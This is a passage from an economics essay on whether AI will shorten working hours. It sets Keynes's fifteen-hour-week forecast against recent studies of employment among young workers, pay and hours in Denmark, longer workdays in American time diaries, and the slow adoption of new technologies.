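| United States | 3,100 | 2,300 | 1,800 |
| Britain | 2,800 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| France | 3,200 | 2,200 | 1,500 |
| Germany | 3,300 | 2,100 | 1,300 |

Fifteen hours a week for 50 weeks would be 750 hours a year. Even Germans work far more than that, and their average is low partly because so many have part-time jobs. The American average has barely changed since about 1980. These averages miss some of the gain in free time, because people now start work later in life and spend many more years in retirement. But far more women now have paid jobs.

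One explanation for the gap is that wants grew with incomes. Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above others, and he granted that relative needs may be insatiable. If everyone gets richer, for example, houses near the best schools just cost more. But he seems to have underestimated how much ordinary wants would grow. Nobody in 1930 could buy antibiotics or a cheap flight to see their grandchildren, and people want those things whether or not their neighbours have them.

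Free time also became more expensive. In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, Harford (2026) imagines a freelance programmer who charges by results and whose AI tool lets her do ten hours' work in two. If she used to earn $500 in a ten-hour day, she can now earn that in two hours, but each hour off costs her $250 instead of $50, so she may well keep working. If her competitors get the same tool, the price of a job could fall by four fifths. She would then need ten hours again to earn $500, and her clients would get the whole benefit.

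Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours have not fallen since the 1980s because the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because even if hourly pay had only tripled since 1930, a worker could now earn in 16 hours what took 47 hours then. That is close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

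Laws and unions also affect working hours. Germans and Americans use much the same machines, yet the average American works about 500 more hours a year. German law guarantees at least four weeks of paid holiday, while American federal law guarantees none. The comparison supports the left accelerationists' view that technology makes shorter hours possible but people have to win them.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

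AI has improved much faster than the machines Keynes had in mind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that AI's scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. Companies have since released much more capable agents, which do long tasks with little help. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). So if AI has had little effect on total employment, weak technology is a poor explanation.

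The effect on total employment does look small. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes research with the Budget Lab at Yale that found the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed remarkably steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. A job is highly exposed if AI could help with many of its tasks. In October 2026 the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence that the American labour market was regaining momentum.

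Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

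Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where workers mainly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mainly use it as an aid. It also fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment rose in those that rely on practice.

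Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms, so a slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation.

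*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment among new graduates of the subjects most exposed to AI falls by 5 percentage points at first, and that their earnings fall by 13 percent. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. These results can both be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main results cover graduates in every subject, including those AI hardly affects, and because graduates who take lower-paid work, such as a computer science graduate working in a shop, are not unemployed. The Census paper finds that moves into lower-paying sectors explain part of the fall in earnings.

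Evidence from firms also suggests that AI is mainly affecting junior jobs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measures each public company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with their weekly use, then compares this exposure with 34.8 million American job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once the study accounted for exposure to agents. This evidence is indirect, because share prices reflect investors' beliefs and advertisements don't directly measure employment. But it suggests that studies of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 may miss the current effects of agents.

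The junior share of staff can fall without any loss of junior jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They found that the junior share fell at the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because the affiliates took on more senior staff. If an office with 50 juniors and 50 seniors adds ten seniors, the junior share drops from 50 to about 45 percent.

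The largest estimate of missing jobs is also the hardest to attribute to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT came out, too soon for AI to have been the main cause at the start.

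### Pay, hours and busier days

The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government records. They compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who did not. The difference was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. They also found no effect among workers who used chatbots every day.

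In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that chatbots saved these workers an average of 3 percent of their time, or a little over an hour in a standard 37-hour Danish week. But 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written.

American time diaries suggest that working days got longer for people in occupations more exposed to AI. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries that 124,385 people outside the technology sector kept for one day each between 2004 and 2023. It compared occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 25th. After ChatGPT's launch, the working week in the more exposed occupations grew by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed ones. The extra hours came out of leisure, especially relaxing,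 socialising and travelling.

Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons. When AI makes people more productive, an extra hour of their work is worth more. Software also makes it easier for employers to monitor effort. And workers with little bargaining power, or whose employers face stiff competition, keep too little of the gain to cut their hours. The last reason matches what happens to Harford's programmer once her competitors catch up.

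The estimate of 3.75 hours probably overstates the effect of chatbots. It is almost a tenth of a 40-hour week, and the data end about a year after the launch, when many workers had yet to try one. The measure of exposure compares job descriptions with AI patents, so it doesn't show who used AI.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan studied AI use at a 200-person American technology company. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that she observed the company for eight months and did more than 40 interviews. Employees took on work that colleagues used to do, sent prompts over lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running at once. They enjoyed the momentum, but some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers will come to expect the extra output that employees first produced out of enthusiasm. The study covered only one company in a hard-working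 industry, so it can't establish how common this is, but it shows how saving time on each task can lead to a fuller day.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, and none of the three found that people worked shorter hours. The Danish time savings are for particular tasks, while the diaries cover the whole day. Denmark's records use employer-reported hours, so they would miss a salaried worker using AI in the evening, which a diary could record. Danish workers may also be better able than Americans to resist longer hours, because Denmark has stronger unions and collective agreements.

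### Adoption and the accelerationist reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that adoption, more than capability, sets the pace of economic change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor compare AI to the industrial revolution, but they also call it a "normal technology", meaning that it has to go through the same stages as electricity. People invent a method, build useful products with it, learn to use them, and then reorganise their work around them.

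Factories took about forty years to reorganize around electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Similarly, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system must still connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes and teach doctors when to overrule it.

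Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* observes that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in greater demand than before. Besides reading scans, radiologists check the patient's history, judge how urgent the case is, talk to other doctors and sign the report.

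Adoption may not stay slow, however. Humlum and Vestergaard note that chatbots spread among workers faster than any earlier technology. An agent that could do a remote employee's whole job would also need much less reorganisation than a new motor, because a manager could instruct it like a new recruit. Start-ups can build around AI from the beginning and take customers from slower firms. Narayanan accepts that progress could depart from past patterns if AI starts to improve itself, though he doesn't expect even that to end jobs overnight.

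Advocates of full automation can accept nearly all of this evidence, because they argue that past automation was always partial. When machines took over one task, people moved to another that machines couldn't do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity, meaning output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain, would barely have grown by 2023. Yet the average American worker works only about a tenth fewer hours a year than in 1950. Even very large productivity gains left most people working full time as long as some tasks still required them.

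This reply is a good defence against the charge that history refutes the end of work, but it also means that history can't support that prediction. If full automation would be unlike anything before, two centuries of rising living standards don't show that its gains would reach people without jobs. If the effects appear only once machines can do the last few tasks, people working long hours to speed up automation will see little sign of progress until it is nearly complete.

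### What to look for in the next few years

Hours, employment and the labour share are most informative together, because each can fall for unrelated reasons. The table applies to patterns that last for several years without a recession.

| Pattern | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hours per worker fall while employment and pay hold up | Faster progress is giving people free time, as believers promise |
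| Employment and the labour share both fall sharply | AI is replacing people, who are freer only if they have other income |
| Hours and employment hold steady while the labour share falls | Owners are gaining, but everyone else has to work as much as before |
| Output grows faster while hours, employment and the labour share hold steady | AI is raising pay without ending work, as Andreessen expects |

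The United States is now closest to the third pattern, though its labour share was falling long before AI could have affected it. The share has dropped by roughly ten percentage points since 2000, or about 0.4 points a year, so a fall of one point a year would be a clear change. American hours per worker fell by only about 2 percent between 2000 and 2024. A fall of 5 percent in five years would give the average worker about 90 more free hours a year, and would be the first good evidence in decades that progress was giving workers more time off.

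The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* regularly updates the payroll figures by age and exposure to AI. If the shortfall spreads from 22-year-olds to experienced workers, and employers start dismissing people as well as hiring fewer, AI is probably replacing whole jobs. If young workers' employment recovers as they learn to use agents, the shortfall will look more like the painful transitions that followed earlier technologies. Steady figures would be evidence against forecasts that work will end soon, such as Musk's ten to twenty years, but they could not rule out full automation later in the century.
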